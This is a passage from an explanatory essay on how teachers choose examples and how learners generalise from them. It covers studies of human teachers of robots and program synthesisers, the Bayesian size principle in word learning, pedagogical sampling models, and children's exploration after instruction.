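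Pashler and Mozer then had students sort cartoon demons into two kinds. Only the height of the horns mattered, but the eyes, nose and shade of the head also varied. Students who began with exaggerated horns scored 69% in the final test, and those who trained on difficult demons throughout scored 49%, no better than guessing. With a larger difference in horn height, the scores were 97.8% and 67.1%. But when Pashler and Mozer told everyone halfway through training that the horns were what mattered, the advantage of starting with exaggerated horns disappeared.

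The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that people learn in the way the model assumes. Pashler and Mozer favour another account, in which people roughly estimate how closely each feature goes with the labels, and an exaggerated difference is easier to notice. Wisniewski and colleagues (2017), in *The benefits of fading in perceptual learning are driven by more than dimensional attention*, argue from experiments with sounds that training that gradually gets harder can do more than pointing out the relevant feature.

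Clear cases can also help when every feature matters. In *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, Basu and Christensen (2013) taught people to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones in computer drawings. The rule combined stem and cap measurements, so no single feature was enough to classify a mushroom. In a pilot study with three features, 13 people scored 53.6% after seeing only the examples closest to the boundary, and 71.7% after seeing random ones. The participants also complained bitterly about the lessons that used only boundary examples.

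In the main study, 54 people each took one lesson with random examples and one with another method. Each lesson had 30 examples, followed by a test. The best method went from easy to hard examples and concentrated on the kinds of mushroom the learner had got wrong or hadn't yet seen. It raised the average score from 61% to 73%, though only 11 people tried it. Concentrating on those kinds without starting with easy examples did not help, apparently because it led to too many hard examples too early.

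A support vector machine could have made good use of the boundary mushrooms, because it compares measurements exactly. People can't compare them that precisely, so two mushrooms on either side of the boundary look nearly the same to them. Someone who starts with clear cases may therefore be teaching the machine in a way that works for people.

### Telling people how to teach

One remedy is to tell people which examples the machine needs. Cakmak and Thomaz tried this with Goldman and Kearns's method for teaching a conjunction, which is to show two examples that fit the concept but differ in every irrelevant feature, and then, for each condition, one example that fails only that condition.

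In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), 24 people taught a robot called Simon the concept "house" with coloured paper shapes. A house had a pink triangle on top and a square below, while the sizes of the pieces and the colour of the square didn't matter. Five well-chosen examples would have identified the concept. Without any advice, 22 people started with a house, but only two showed another house that changed all the irrelevant features at once. Six people gave enough examples to rule out every other concept, using about eleven on average.

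Another 20 people taught a simulated version of Simon, first without advice and then with it. Half were asked to use as few examples as possible, and the other half were given the best strategy in three steps. The strategy made the robot's early progress much faster, but only three of the ten people who received it identified the concept exactly, and only one did so in five examples. That share was no higher than before the advice, when eight of the 20 had identified a concept exactly.

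Most people managed to show the robot two members of the concept. They had more trouble with the near misses, because they often changed the same feature again instead of moving on to the next one. For example, if the robot has already learned that the bottom piece can't be green, showing it an orange one teaches it nothing new.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, repeated the test online with 160 people and concepts such as "angry face", which depended on the eyebrows and the mouth. The faces had either eight or sixteen features that could vary. Of the 80 people without advice, 17 identified the concept, compared with 41 of the 80 who received step-by-step instructions. After the minimum number of examples, the learner could correctly classify 39% of all possible faces in the first group and 82% in the second. (It answered only when every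 concept in its version space agreed, so "not sure" counted against it.)

Even with the instructions, only 17 people taught with the fewest possible examples, although 57 reported no problems. Everyone who described trouble following the steps mentioned the near misses, which required them to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person show two very different members, and that the learner then change one feature at a time and ask whether the result still belongs.

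For many learners, nobody knows which examples teach best, so Cakmak and Thomaz also tested looser advice to vary the members of the concept as much as possible and choose non-members that are almost members. For the faces, this helped less than the step-by-step instructions, partly because people didn't know how many examples to give.

They also gave such advice to some of the people teaching a program to recognize photographs of polar bears by their colours. Those who received it chose more pictures of other animals in the snow, and their programs were more accurate after five examples, though both groups' programs were nearly perfect by the end. The advised group also chose one picture of a panda more often. A panda looks like a polar bear to a person, but this picture was not a boundary example for a program that compared only colours. To find boundary examples, the teacher has to know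 which features the learner uses.

### Text patterns

People sometimes produce near misses without advice. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 39 people to write examples that would teach a friend four patterns: three or more a's, exactly five digits, text ending in "s", and text in square brackets. Participants could write as many examples as they liked and gave between one and 13 for each pattern. They mislabelled 6.6% of the examples.

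Many examples came in clusters of nearly identical strings. One person gave 12345 as a member and soon afterwards 1234A as a non-member. Another paired "[dog]" with "dog", then "[cat]" with "cat" and "[123]" with "123". When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were at most two small edits apart, they found an average of 3.27 clusters per set, compared with about five expected by chance. The first string was a member in 102 clusters and a non-member in 28.

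These teachers still tended to start with an example of the concept, but they moved almost immediately to examples near its boundary. The material may explain part of the difference from the graspability experiment, since a teacher can turn a five-digit string into a near miss by changing one character but can't edit a photograph of a sofa to make the sofa borderline graspable.

Ouyang and Frank then showed each set of examples to ten other people, who tried to guess the pattern. Many succeeded, but some thought the five digits had to be in increasing order. That is a reasonable guess from 12345, which is probably the first five-digit string that comes to mind. A teacher who picks the most familiar example of a concept can easily pick one that also fits a second pattern. When the pattern was three or more a's, some people guessed that any repeated letter would do, which "aaa" alone can't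 rule out.

### Programs

Accidental patterns cause more trouble when the learner is a program-synthesis system, which writes a computer program from examples of inputs and outputs. Its hypothesis space is a huge set of possible programs. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (*Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, 2026) tested whether people give such systems enough examples to find the right program.

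Hocquette and colleagues asked 39 people, 25 of them with a background in computer science, to teach six simple operations on lists of numbers. The participants read a description of each operation and could give up to ten examples, but received no feedback. The researchers then gave the examples, without the description, to five systems, including a small language model trained on code. They tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases and recorded the score of whichever system did best. The default score was 50%.

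| Operation | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last element | 89% | 93% |
| Count the elements | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Check whether the list is in order | 85% | 74% |

An expert who knew how the systems worked wrote a set of examples for each of the six operations, and at least one system learned all six perfectly from them. The expert also used fewer examples than the participants. Three were enough to teach the largest element, while the participants gave between six and seven on average. A background in computer science made no significant difference.

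Some participants misunderstood an operation or made a slip, but systems still learned wrong concepts when those examples were removed. One person taught "in order" with four correct examples, labeling [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] as in order and [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] and [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] as not in order. A system learned that a list is in order if its second number is at least as large as its first. Another person's ordered lists all began with 0 or 1, and the only unordered one began with 3, so a system learned to check whether the first number was less than 2.

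All these lists are typical examples, and a person would probably recognize the intended rules at once, but the systems accepted simpler rules that happened to fit. A teacher who knows about this preference for simple rules can also use it. Given two lists of four numbers, a system learned to return the fourth element instead of the last. The expert instead used a single list of six numbers, because "the sixth element" takes longer to express in the system's language than "the last element".

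Randomly generated lists often worked better than the participants' lists. After two examples, random lists led to significantly higher accuracy than lists from either group. After all ten examples, the difference was significant only for the computer scientists, and only when their lists were compared with random lists of about the same length as the participants' lists. Random numbers are less tidy than the ones people choose, so the examples of the concept are less likely to all share an irrelevant pattern.

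The experiment was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because a person who wants a program from a current language model can describe the task in words. The description "check whether the list is in order" would rule out most of these mistakes. But a description can also leave details open, and *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) proposes that the system ask multiple-choice questions about them. If a table has several rows for the same user, for example, the system could ask whether the program should return one row per user or one for each user and date. The user then doesn't have to think of an example that distinguishes the two or work out the correct output for a whole table, but still depends on the system to ask about the right detail.

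## What three similar examples of a new word imply

Children learn words mostly from positive examples. A parent points at dogs and calls them dogs, but seldom points at a cat and says it isn't a dog. Positive examples alone would not be enough for the learner in Goldman and Kearns's model, because every dog is also an animal, so no number of dogs can rule out that "dog" means any animal. Yet two- and three-year-olds are good at working out what a word covers from a few examples.

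Xu and Tenenbaum, in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), explain this by how surprising the examples would be under each possible meaning. In their first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet who spoke another language find the objects he wanted. The students saw photographs of one or three objects with a new name, such as "fep", and picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A single example might be a Dalmatian. A set of three added two more Dalmatians, two other dogs (a terrier and a mutt) or two other animals (a toucan and a pig).

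In a later experiment, 36 children aged three and four learned names for toys and then answered "Is this a fep?" about ten others. Children who saw only one example heard its name three times, so every child heard the word equally often. The table shows how often each group extended the name to other toys. It uses dogs as an example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

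| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both groups applied the name to about 95% of further Dalmatians whether they had seen one Dalmatian or three, but they extended it to far fewer other dogs after seeing three. In an earlier version, where children chose freely from all 24 toys, the drop for other dogs was smaller, from 31% to 13%.

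Elimination can't explain the drop, because the second and third Dalmatians fit every meaning that the first one fits. Counting how often the word goes with each feature doesn't explain it either, because every fep so far has been both a Dalmatian and a dog.

### The size principle

Suppose someone draws the examples at random from the concept itself. If the concept contains K objects, each has a 1/K chance of being drawn. If the person makes n independent draws and puts each object back before the next, any particular sequence has probability (1/K)ⁿ. For a hypothesis h and a set X of n examples, the likelihood is therefore:

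P(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ if h contains every example in X, and 0 otherwise

Examples are more probable under a smaller concept that contains them all than under a larger one, and the smaller concept's advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

For example, suppose a town has 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians. A learner considers only two meanings for "fep", "dog" and "Dalmatian", and initially thinks "dog" is 20 times as plausible. Any given Dalmatian has a 1/10 chance of being chosen as an example if the word means "Dalmatian" and a 1/100 chance if it means "dog". Each Dalmatian she is shown therefore multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" by ten.

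| Dalmatians seen | Odds | Chance that a terrier is a fep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for "dog" | 95% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 for "dog" | 67% |
| 2 | 5 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 17% |
| 3 | 50 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 2% |

If "fep" meant "dog", three feps chosen at random would all be Dalmatians only one time in a thousand. Xu and Tenenbaum call such a result a suspicious coincidence.

Varied examples support a broader meaning. A single terrier rules out "Dalmatian", and three different dogs would be an unlikely sample if "fep" meant "animal". With 1,000 animals in the town, the three dogs favour "dog" over "animal" by a factor of a thousand. This fits the responses of the adults, who accepted 91% of the other dogs after seeing three different dogs, but only 76% after seeing one Dalmatian.

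The size principle helps a learner generalise only if the prior favours a few natural concepts. If every possible set of objects were equally plausible beforehand, the learner would always choose the set containing only the examples and would never extend the word to anything new.

Xu and Tenenbaum built their prior from the students' ratings of how similar pairs of objects were. They grouped the objects into nested clusters and measured each cluster's size by the dissimilarity within it. As Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, the model includes only 12 of the more than 30,000 sets that can be formed from 15 animals. When one dog of another breed is called a fep, the model gives a terrier a 71% chance of being a fep too. With three dogs of that breed, the chance falls to 12%. The adults' figures were close to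 these, at 76% and 16%.

The model also includes an adjustable preference for everyday categories like "dog" over narrower and broader ones. Children extended the name to only 40% of the other dogs after one example, which suggests this preference is weaker in children than in adults. Xu and Tenenbaum think adults may have acquired it by noticing how people use words.

### Where the examples came from

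Psychologists call it strong sampling when examples are drawn at random from the concept. Under weak sampling, objects are chosen without regard to the concept, and someone who knows the concept then labels them.

Suppose a girl picks up three toy Dalmatians because she likes the spots, and asks whether each one is a fep. The answer is yes every time, as it would be whether "fep" meant "dog" or "Dalmatian", and the word had no influence on which toys she picked. If she drew from a collection of N toys, the probability of the examples is (1/N)ⁿ under every meaning that fits, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. In the town example, the odds would stay at 20 to 1 for "dog". As Perfors puts it in *Bayesian inference in word learning* (2014), when the learner chooses the items and they all turn out to be feps, it doesn't follow that only those items are feps.

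Weak sampling leaves the learner with elimination alone. Standard machine learning algorithms usually assume something close to weak sampling.

In a separate study with 14 adults and 24 children, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people take into account who chose the examples. Everyone ended up with three named objects of the same narrow kind. For some, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. The others received one from the teacher and picked two more themselves. Those who picked their own examples extended the word more broadly, as the theory predicts.

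The difference among the adults was about 1.5 standard deviations, but with so few people the confidence interval ran from almost zero to nearly three. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated the study five times. Their first attempt, conducted online with 195 people analyzed, found a difference of only 0.17 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. The five attempts together confirmed the effect but put it well below the original estimate. The first result may have been weak because the online "teacher" was only a one-line written promise to circle some examples.

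Strong and weak sampling are extremes, as Navarro, Dry and Lee point out in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), and people differ widely in how far they assume that examples come from the concept. Even a slight belief in strong sampling can matter a great deal. Suppose the learner in the town thinks each example had a 10% chance of coming from the concept and a 90% chance of coming from all 1,000 animals. One Dalmatian is then 5.7 times as probable under "Dalmatian" as under "dog". Three are about 190 times as probable, which still puts "Dalmatian" ahead by 9 to 1. (Strong sampling is still random. A teacher who deliberately picks the most helpful examples gives the learner more to go on.)

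### One at a time or all together

Outside a laboratory, a child rarely sees three Dalmatians side by side. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) tested whether three similar examples still narrow the meaning people give a new word when the examples appear one after another. When all the examples were on the screen together, 19 adults extended the name to 48% of the other dogs (or the equivalent peppers and trucks) after one example and 11% after three, similar to the earlier results.

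Another 20 adults saw the three examples one at a time, for one second each, in a repeating cycle. They accepted 31% after one example and 53% after three, so the effect reversed. A third group saw six examples one at a time. The size principle predicts much stronger narrowing with six, but this group accepted 52% after six and 40% after one, a difference that was not reliable.

Spencer and colleagues argue that the narrowing comes from comparison. Someone who sees three green peppers side by side may notice that each has a dark patch near the stem, and then reject peppers without one. Someone who sees them one at a time keeps only a general impression of light green. *Word learning as category formation* (2025) describes a model that works along these lines, giving more weight to features that recur across the examples. The paper reports that this model makes the same prediction as Bayesian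 inference when the examples appear together. The narrowing in that condition therefore doesn't show that people are weighing up a coincidence.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, found that the studies also differed in the order of their questions. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults answered the single-example questions first, whereas Spencer and colleagues' sequential experiments began with the sets of similar examples. Lewis and Frank ran twelve online experiments with 50 people each, varying the order, the timing and two smaller details. The table gives the range of effect sizes in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean people generalized more narrowly after three examples than after one.

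| Presentation | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| One at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

When the single examples came first, the narrowing was just as strong with sequential presentation. It vanished or reversed when the sets of three came first, mainly because people then generalized narrowly from the single example too. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has already seen three Dalmatians treats the next one as a fourth. The size principle would then predict narrow generalization from that single example as well.

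Spencer and colleagues had already tested the effect of order in two extra experiments, which presented the sets of three first and kept all the examples visible. They concluded that order made no difference, but their figures fit Lewis and Frank's account better. The figures for one and three examples were 25% and 17% in one experiment and 16% and 11% in the other, much closer together than the original 48% and 11%.

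The order account has weak points too. People normally expect a new word to have a new meaning, and the single example often had a different name from the earlier three, yet the name made no difference. Lewis and Frank think participants may not have paid attention to it. Order also can't explain why Spencer and colleagues' participants accepted 53% of the other dogs after three sequential examples, because those questions came first. Lewis and Frank saw a similar increase. Their only explanation, which they call "highly speculative", is that sequential examples left people less certain and so more likely to fall back on the everyday category.

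Xu and Tenenbaum removed the influence of order with the children by giving one example to one group and three to another. The children given three still interpreted the word more narrowly, but they could see all the examples at once. The evidence for narrowing is therefore stronger when examples appear together than when they are spread out in time.

### Children who know more categories

Jenkins and colleagues tested the Bayesian model's prediction that children who know more categories should narrow a new word's meaning more, since a child who has no concept of a Labrador can't conclude that "fep" means "Labrador". In simulations based on what parents said their children knew, the correlation between knowledge and narrowing was 0.82.

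The real children did the opposite. Jenkins and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with 41 children and grouped them by how many of the relevant category names they knew. Those who knew fewer extended the new word to 26% of the other dogs after one example and to none after three. Those who knew more did not narrow the word's meaning.

The researchers then put ribbons on two of the three toys, in case some children had thought they were the same object. Among 23 new children, those who knew fewer categories accepted 6% after three examples, and those who knew more accepted 35%. Since adults do narrow a word's meaning after three similar examples, the ability to do so would have to weaken in knowledgeable preschoolers and return later.

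Each of these comparisons involved only about ten children per group, and the second experiment reused the single-example group from the first. Even so, changing the model's preference for everyday categories did not reproduce the result. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the model might fit the result if it also accounted for what children know about how words are formed.

### The same example again

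The formula for the size principle assumes that each object is put back after it is drawn, so the same Dalmatian, say Max, can be drawn repeatedly. If all three draws produce Max, the best hypothesis is that "fep" is his name, because a concept with Max as its only member makes those examples certain. The chance of drawing Max three times is one in a thousand if "fep" means "Dalmatian" and one in a million if it means "dog".

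The children in the toy experiment instead seem to have counted one object named three times as a single example. After hearing the object called a fep three times, they still accepted 96% of the nearly identical objects and 40% of the objects in the next widest category.

This is sensible if the repetition has a cause unrelated to the word's meaning. A child may see Max every day because the dog lives next door, and seeing him again doesn't show which other dogs are feps. Linguists call each distinct item a type and each occurrence of it a token, so Max on three days is one type and three tokens.

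Perfors, Ransom and Navarro tested the difference with 414 adults in *People ignore token frequency when deciding how widely to generalize* (2014). The participants played museum curators who had inherited a collection of bracelets, each with a pattern or an inscription in invented syllables. All saw the same ten types, but some saw each type once and others saw each ten times. Everyone then rated whether 15 bracelets belonged to the collection.

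Every original bracelet had a middle section of one kind of element between two equally long runs of another. Some test bracelets kept this structure with longer runs, some had the same kinds of elements in any order, and some had entirely different elements. Participants who saw a hundred bracelets generalized almost exactly as far as those who saw ten. Keeping the earlier bracelets on the screen made people slightly stricter, but ten times as many examples still made almost no difference, so forgetting doesn't explain the result.

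Xie, Navarro and Hayes found the same contrast with animals in *Adding types, but not tokens, affects property induction* (2020). When participants learned that more kinds of bird had some property, they became more willing to extend it to very similar animals and less willing to extend it to others. Seeing the same bird again helped them recognize it later, so they had registered the repetitions, but it had little effect on how far they extended the property.

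Repetition can still affect other things. Houghton, Harmon and Kapatsinski, in *The effects of type and token frequency on generalization*, cite evidence that speakers are more likely to use a frequent word form in a new context, even when the frequency comes from repeats. That concerns which form a speaker reaches for, not where a category ends. (In machine training repeats have yet another effect, since each one can change the model's weights again.)

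Even new types don't narrow a concept in every task. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, compared generalizing from one category with sorting items into several. Leading models of sorting predict that people will put more new items in a category that has more examples, while models of generalization predict that more examples will narrow the category. People behaved differently in the two tasks. A developer who labels some requests "refuse" and others "answer" has set a sorting task, so extra examples of refusals may not make the learner's idea of harm more precise.

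### Language models

A developer might want a language model to give short answers to every question, but write a prompt whose three demonstrations are all about cooking. A model that assumes strong sampling could conclude that the rule applies only to cooking, while one that assumes weak sampling has no such reason to narrow it.

The experiments with people don't settle which of these a model would do. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people could extend a new grammatical pattern from form alone, but the models did so only when they could use an analogy in meaning. The models also did consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones.

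That experiment concerned grammar, not the size principle. A direct test would show a model one or three Dalmatians labeled with a new word and ask whether the word applies to other dogs. It would also vary what the model is told about how the examples were chosen. A model that narrows the word's meaning equally whether the examples were drawn at random from the things the word names or picked by the learner would not be following the size principle.

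## What learners infer when they know a teacher chose the examples

A parent teaching a child the word "dog" will probably pick dogs that look different from one another, rather than three Dalmatians. If a child who expects this hears a new word for three Dalmatians, the child can be more confident that it means "Dalmatian" than the size principle alone would justify, because a parent who meant all dogs could have chosen better examples.

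Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put this reasoning into two linked equations. They call the teacher's side of it pedagogical sampling, meaning that she chooses examples so that the learner will infer a particular concept. If h is the concept and d is the example or set of examples, the teacher's choice is:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

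The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe more strongly in the right concept, and the number α sets how much she favours them. If α is 0, she picks at random from the examples that fit the concept. If α is 1, she is twice as likely to pick an example that produces twice the belief. If α is very large, she almost always picks the example that produces the strongest belief.

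The learner uses Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the probability of the examples:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random and work out what a learner would believe. The next step is to work out what a teacher would show that learner, then what a learner who expects this would believe, and so on until the answers stop changing.

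### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a parking permit covers either cars only or both cars and motorbikes, and a newcomer finds the two equally plausible. An attendant explains the permit by pointing at a randomly chosen vehicle it covers. He always points at a car if the permit covers cars only, but does so half the time if it covers both. Pointing at a car is therefore twice as likely under "cars only", so a newcomer who sees him do it believes "cars only" with probability 2/3.

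Suppose the attendant knows this and wants to teach the wider permit, with α = 1. The newcomer would give the wider permit a probability of 1/3 if he pointed at a car and 1 if he pointed at a motorbike. He chooses between them in proportion to these probabilities, so he points at a car a quarter of the time. If the newcomer expects this, a car is four times as probable under "cars only" as under the wider permit, and seeing him point at one raises her belief in "cars only" to 4/5.

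| Round | Chance that he points at a car if the permit covers both | Her belief in "cars only" after he points at a car |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

The learner's belief keeps rising towards certainty. If she had only eliminated concepts, it would have stayed at 1/2, because a car fits both permits. The size principle raises it to 2/3, and the rest of the increase comes from her reasoning that a helpful attendant would have pointed at a motorbike if he could. How far her belief rises depends on α. With α = 2, it passes 99% after two rounds, but with α = 1/2 it never gets above 3/4.

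The equations also have a perverse solution, in which the attendant points at a motorbike to mean "cars only" and at a car to mean "cars and motorbikes". If the attendant and the learner each expect the other to use this code, neither has a reason to change. Goldman and Kearns's model rules out this kind of collusion. Shafto and colleagues avoid it by starting from random examples with true labels, so a motorbike starts with zero probability of appearing as an example of "cars only" and stays at zero in later rounds.

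### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the equations on three kinds of concept, with α fixed at 1. In the rectangle game, 18 students saw a rectangle on a screen and clicked points to help someone else work out where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. When the students had two points to place, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge, after adjusting for the size of each area.

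Another 26 students saw marked points, which they believed a teacher had chosen, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher meant. When both points were inside the rectangle, they tended to draw it with the points near its corners. A further 29 students, who picked their own two points and then found out whether each was inside, didn't show this tendency. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two groups saw different points.

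In the greenhouse example, two corners were enough only if the teacher knew that the learner always chooses the smallest box. The learner in the rectangle game has a reason to choose the smallest rectangle containing the points, since a helpful teacher with a larger one in mind would have placed them farther apart.

The second experiment used a prototype concept, which has typical and less typical members but no sharp boundary. The members were 27 "widgets", cards that each showed a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long. Most of the lines were near the middle of that range. Shafto and colleagues asked 28 people to choose three cards that would teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one, whereas random draws would most often have produced three medium lines.

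Another 84 people then saw three of the cards and rated how likely various new lines were to be widgets. Some saw cards a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones. Independently of this, half the conditions described the cards as a teacher's choice and half as a random sample. People accepted a narrower range of lengths when they believed a teacher had chosen the cards. This is better evidence than the rectangle game, because the description changed people's conclusions even when the source of the cards was the same. The size principle can't explain this difference either, since all the cards were members of the concept.

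In the third experiment, 30 students had to teach a learner how three invented variables affected one another. They could switch on two variables in turn, or the same one twice, and the learner would see what else came on. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher for all three kinds of causal structure, though each correlation is based on only six possible choices.

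Suppose a learner sees the teacher switch on A twice, and B and C come on both times. A may cause both B and C, or the three may form a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. But a teacher who wanted to show the chain would have used one of her turns to switch on B. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the actions leaned towards the first structure, while those who thought the actions came from someone trying to work out the system had no clear preference.

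Across the rectangle and causal experiments, learners who had first played the teacher showed all seven effects the model predicted, while learners without that experience showed only four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the first group could remember which examples they had used for each concept, so they didn't have to work out a teacher's reasoning from scratch.

The model predicts that teachers will sometimes choose clear examples over ones near the boundary. In a 1997 experiment by Judith Avrahami and others, people teaching categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart mostly chose clear members. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this preference by assuming that the learner sees each example slightly inaccurately and might mistake a borderline member for a non-member. That risk gives teachers a reason to use clear cases even when the learner knows which feature matters.

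Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same equations for a harder problem in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. Each of 151 teachers had to convey three short bead patterns with one ten-bead necklace. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three patterns, but the first fits only 13 other sets of three patterns and the second fits 46, so the first scores higher under the model. The teachers also made simpler necklaces than random choice would produce.

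When 295 other people tried to work out the patterns, they did better with the model's necklaces than with random ones, and best with necklaces made by people. Ham and colleagues think the human teachers also expected learners to read a necklace from left to right. The model and this expectation together explained the teachers' choices better than either did alone.

### What an omitted example means

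If a helpful teacher shows everything that matters, the learner can infer that whatever the teacher leaves out doesn't matter. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested whether young children reason this way. They built a toy from coloured pipes with four hidden functions: one tube squeaked, another lit up, a pad played music, and a mirror inside a third tube showed the child's face in reverse.

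Eighty-five children aged four to six each saw the toy in one of four ways. In the teaching condition, an adult said she would show how her toy worked and made it squeak twice. In the second, she did the same but then interrupted herself, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and in the fourth, she only looked at the toy. In all four conditions, she then left the child to play and "figure out how this toy works".

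| What the adult did | Different actions the child tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Found the squeak by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Children who received the lesson explored less and found fewer of the other functions. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because it included the same demonstration and the same friendly attention. The only difference was that the child had another explanation for why the adult had shown just one function.

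A second experiment with 64 children tested whether children draw the same inference from a lesson meant for someone else. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that a lesson for another child is informative because that child probably knows about as much as the listener, whereas a parent may need to see different things. They acknowledge that the children may have paid less attention to their parents.

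The main result has held up reasonably well. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) tested 148 preschoolers with a new toy. Children who watched a lesson tried 4.44 kinds of action, compared with about six in the other conditions. The children who watched a lesson also found fewer functions than children who played without any intervention, although the main comparison among the four experimental groups was not significant for this measure.

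In one of those groups, the adult said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" only after the children had discovered a function themselves. These children went on to try an average of 5.75 kinds of action. A plausible explanation under the model is that the adult had not chosen which function they found, and so had not passed over the others. But another analysis of the same data found that the adult's comment reduced exploration on average across both ways of learning the function, so this exception is somewhat uncertain.

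An omission should count for more when the teacher was more likely to include the missing case. Suppose a child thinks there is a 90% chance that the adult would have shown a second function if the toy had one. The omission then multiplies the odds against a second function by ten. If the child thinks the chance was only 10%, because the adult was in a hurry or hardly knew the toy, the omission multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. The gap in the developer's refusal examples should count for just as little if she probably never thought of harmful requests in plain wording.

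### When the teacher was not choosing

In the widget experiment, people accepted the narrowest range of lengths when they saw random cards but falsely believed a teacher had picked them. Random cards tend to come from the middle of the range, so a learner who thinks a teacher chose the shortest and longest to mark its limits will underestimate how much widgets vary in length.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. It sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone just walking somewhere might take either route, but someone teaching the robot would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. With the same numbers as in the parking permit example, a robot that assumes the person is just walking somewhere believes with probability 2/3 that grass is forbidden, while one that assumes she is teaching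 may be almost certain. That certainty is unjustified if she was not thinking about the robot.

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real teacher as someone who is just walking. Milli and Dragan prove that this is never the worse of the two mistakes when the person and the robot share a goal. Let T₁ be a person who teaches and T₀ one who doesn't. Let L₁ be a learner who assumes teaching and L₀ one who doesn't. If U measures how well a pair does, then:

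U(T₁, L₁) ≥ U(T₁, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₁)

The first step holds because L₁ is by definition the best learner for someone who teaches. The second holds because a person who adapts her behaviour to L₀ does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. The third holds because L₀ is the best learner for someone who isn't teaching. Wrongly assuming help therefore ranks last. The proof doesn't give the size of the differences. Assuming no help is safer but not always better, because a learner that correctly assumes help does best of all.

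In practice, a learner may not do better by assuming it is being taught, even when the person is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan recorded 60 people moving around a grid, some of whom knew that a learner would see their route. Two simulated robots then inferred from the routes which coloured tiles lost points. Only one robot assumed that the person was teaching. It did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were teaching, though that difference could have been due to chance.

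The result is surprising because the robot's model of teaching predicted people's behaviour quite well. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that the problem came from differences in how much people adapt to a learner, but letting the robot estimate this for each person had no effect. They suggest building learners that are easy to teach, instead of learners that make increasingly elaborate assumptions about their teachers.

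### Machines that teach

A neural network teacher can arrive at the perverse solution from the parking example. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained one network, the teacher, to choose examples and another, the student, to guess the concept from them. Training both together produced codes. For example, the student could identify a rectangle from two points that had no clear relation to it.

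They then trained the student on random examples of each concept, kept it fixed, and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. This is roughly one round of the parking calculation. The teacher now gave points near opposite corners of the rectangle. To teach "ape" with two photographs, it might choose an orangutan and a siamang, whose smallest shared category is apes. To teach a concept such as "red", it had to find two pictures with nothing else in common, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. It found such a pair 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random pairs and 0% for the networks trained together.

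The student in this arrangement treats its examples as random, not as chosen to help it, but still benefits from a good teacher. Milli and Dragan prove that this is the safer pairing.

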